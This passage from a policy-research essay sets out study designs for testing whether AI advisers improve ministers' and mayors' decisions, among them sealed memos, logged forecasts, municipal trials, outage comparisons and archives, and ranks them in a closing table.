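In the most direct study, a government would randomly give half its ministers' offices an AI tool and compare their work with the other half's. American researchers have run a similar experiment without AI, randomly offering some congressional offices a programme that connects them with researchers. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, those offices came to place 7% more value on evidence for understanding problems. The team also looked for research terms in the bills the offices introduced.

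Bills are public, so researchers can study them without access to secret material. Scott, Collier and colleagues, in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, similarly used American state legislators' public statements to measure their use of research. But public statements can show only that a politician cites more evidence. To judge whether AI improved a minister's decisions, graders with security clearance would have to read the files without knowing which offices had the AI tool.

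The comparison would estimate the effect of offering the tool to an office, whether or not staff use it. Its main weakness is the small sample, because with ten offices in each group it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, twice the average laboratory gain. It would also be hard to keep the groups separate, since ministers change jobs and see one another every week, and a private secretary without official access can still use a chatbot on a phone.

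In a staggered introduction, every office eventually gets the tool and a lottery decides the order. Ministers may find this easier to accept than a trial in which some offices never get it. In any month, researchers compare offices that already have the tool with those still waiting, so a crisis that affects all of them does not distort the result.

Wang and Baiocchi add offices that never get the tool during the study and offices that start with it and lose it on a random date. This design can estimate all the effects in the table, but it leaves few offices for each pattern of access. A study with five periods needs ten patterns, so a cabinet of 20 would have two offices per pattern. In the simulations where users became steadily more deferential, the design needed at least 175 decision-makers, and often far more, to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising single decisions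 did. It is therefore better suited to a civil service, or to several governments together, than to one cabinet. The supplier must also leave the model unchanged during the study, because an update would look like habituation.

### Sealed memos

Researchers can learn a good deal about an AI adviser without showing its advice to a minister. An official outside the minister's office gives the system the same file the minister receives and asks for a recommendation, with probabilities for the main outcomes. The system's response goes into a sealed, dated record before the minister decides. Wang and Baiocchi note that a trial can run a tool "silently" in this way and record what it would have recommended.

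Researchers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. For choices with no checkable answer, experts could compare the memo with the department's submission, with both in the same layout and their authorship hidden. The experts should grade them before the outcome is known so that hindsight doesn't affect the grades.

Sealed memos would let researchers measure how often the AI is right when it and the minister disagree, which is one of the largest unknowns in any estimate of how much AI could help. If the AI were right in 62 of 100 disagreements, the margin of error would run from about 52% to 72%, enough to say that it was probably right more often than the minister. If the two disagreed on a third of questions, as people and AI did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, collecting 100 disagreements would take about 300 memos. A single minister would need years to supply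 that many, but a dozen ministers might do so in a year.

The method cannot show whether the minister would have followed the memo or what would have happened as a result. It may also mislead if the minister has already consulted a chatbot, because that makes the minister's decision more likely to match the memo.

Sealing memos also creates an ethical problem, because one might contain a correct warning that a vaccine is unsafe. Someone outside the study should therefore read every memo and have the power to break the seal, and the researchers should report how often seals are broken.

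### Logged forecasts

A forecasting log would let researchers use the laboratory's two-step design in government. Ministers and advisers would estimate the probability that an event will happen by a set date, read a forecast, and then estimate the probability again. The forecast would come from either the AI or a human analyst, chosen at random. Some questions should come with no forecast, to show how much people improve just by thinking again.

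Suppose a minister puts the chance of a severe flu season at 50%, reads an AI forecast of 70% and moves to 65%. The minister's Brier score improves from 0.25 to about 0.12 if the season is severe, and worsens to about 0.42 if it is mild. Over many questions, researchers can use the log to measure how far leaders move towards forecasts that prove accurate and towards those that prove inaccurate, and whether they move less when a forecast is politically unwelcome.

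Officials can answer questions that ask for probabilities, as they did for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) gives an example in which they estimated the chance that Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by a certain date. Ministers have more to lose by answering. A minister's written estimate that their own policy has a 40% chance of working would embarrass them if it leaked, and could come up at an inquiry. Ministers might refuse to answer, or give 50% for every question.

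A government could reduce this risk by storing the answers without names and releasing only averages. It could also begin with advisers, whose forecasts matter because they shape what the minister hears.

Both the number of people and the number of events limit such a study, as they did when executives all forecast Nvidia's share price. Ten ministers forecasting the same 20 events would produce only 20 outcomes. Ministers can also influence some of the outcomes they forecast, so questions about flu, prices or foreign elections are safer than questions about whether a minister's own bill will pass.

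### Trials in cities and regions

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities. Hjort and colleagues argue that the mayors of these municipalities resemble many heads of state because voters elect them directly and they have considerable personal power over policy. Mayors also face many of the pressures missing from laboratories, including pressure from voters, party rivals and the local press.

A good trial would study a decision that every city makes and can check within a year, such as the forecast of tax revenue that city budgets usually include. Researchers could offer an AI forecaster to randomly chosen cities, then compare two forecasts, the one in the finance office's first draft and the one the mayor approves, with what each city collects. This would show whether any improvement in the finance office's forecast remains in the version the mayor approves.

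A trial that includes every mayor in a country may still be too small if most of them don't use the forecasting tool. Suppose the tool raises accuracy by 8.7 points on a yes-or-no question, such as whether revenue will fall, but only 38% of mayors use it, the same share that came to the session in Brasília. The average gain across all cities with access is then 3.3 points, and the trial needs nearly 7,000 cities in total to detect it. If 80% use the tool, the trial needs about 1,560. Getting more mayors to open the forecast would therefore help researchers more than adding another thousand cities.

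Results from a trial with mayors would transfer best to routine national decisions that get little press coverage. They would be a weaker guide to decisions about war or intelligence, because mayors do not command armies and rarely work from classified files. A small city may have one finance official where a ministry has six layers of review, so the trial could overstate how much advice reaches a minister intact.

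### Bans, outages and archives

Sometimes an office loses a tool for reasons unrelated to any study, such as a security agency banning a chatbot or a supplier's service failing for a fortnight. Researchers can then compare offices that used the tool heavily with offices that hardly used it. If the average forecast error rises from 10% to 14% in the heavy users and from 10% to 11% in the others, the loss of the tool probably accounts for three of the four percentage points.

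Comparing offices that use AI heavily with other offices before and after a ban assumes that both would otherwise have changed in the same way. This assumption fails if the ban followed a scandal that also made heavy users more cautious. Officials may also switch to another product. A short outage may show only that people can wait for the service to return.

Losing a tool can also lower accuracy by more than having it raised accuracy. In the week-20 example, people who lose the AI fall from 64% to 57%, a drop of 7 points, although having it all along had raised their accuracy by only 4. The other 3 points come from skills they had lost. A government that judged the tool by the drop in accuracy during an outage would overstate its value.

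Archives are slower but can cover the most secret decisions. A government could keep the prompts, answers, model version and every draft of a submission, then open them to cleared researchers after five years and to the public later. Historians have learned much about American presidents from records of their meetings with advisers. With AI logs and drafts, they could also see whether an option suggested by a chatbot reached the cabinet and who removed any warning about the model's errors.

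Researchers can seldom isolate a cause from such records, so the records would be more useful if the government had introduced the tool to offices in a random order and recorded that order. The most serious gap would be private use, because ministers who know that historians will read their prompts may ask their real questions on their own phones.

### Which studies to run first

The table ranks the studies by how much we would probably learn from them relative to their cost and risk. In it, a sceptic expects AI advice to make no useful difference to leaders' decisions, and an optimist expects most of the gain seen in the laboratory to carry over to those decisions.

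| Rank | Study | Should change a sceptic's mind | Should change an optimist's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sealed memos | The AI is right in clearly more than half of its disagreements with ministers | It is right in clearly less than half |
| 2 | Logged forecasts | Leaders' scores improve, even when the AI's forecasts are unwelcome | Leaders move mainly towards welcome forecasts, and their scores do not improve |
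| 3 | City and regional trials | Mayors approve more accurate forecasts in the second year as well as the first | Only the first drafts improve, or the gain fades with use |
| 4 | Staggered introduction in several governments | Graders prefer the final decisions of offices with the tool after a year of use | Officials' drafts improve but ministers' decisions do not |
| 5 | Archives and logs | Ministers repeatedly corrected mistakes after AI advice pointed them out | AI errors reached the cabinet more often than AI corrections did |
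| 6 | Bans and outages | Heavy users' work falls back to its level before the tool, while other offices' work is unchanged | Heavy users lose the tool for months and their work does not suffer |
| 7 | Randomised access within one cabinet | A very large gain that a second government repeats | A loss large enough to detect with so few offices |

Sealed memos come first because they are cheap and their result affects whether the other studies are worth running. If the AI is usually wrong when it disagrees with ministers, a government has little reason to show them its advice, even in a trial. Randomised access within one cabinet comes last because almost any plausible result would be too imprecise to settle an argument. Archives rank fifth only because their results arrive late, but the government has to begin keeping the records before any of the other studies start, since nobody can recover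 prompts that a private office has deleted.
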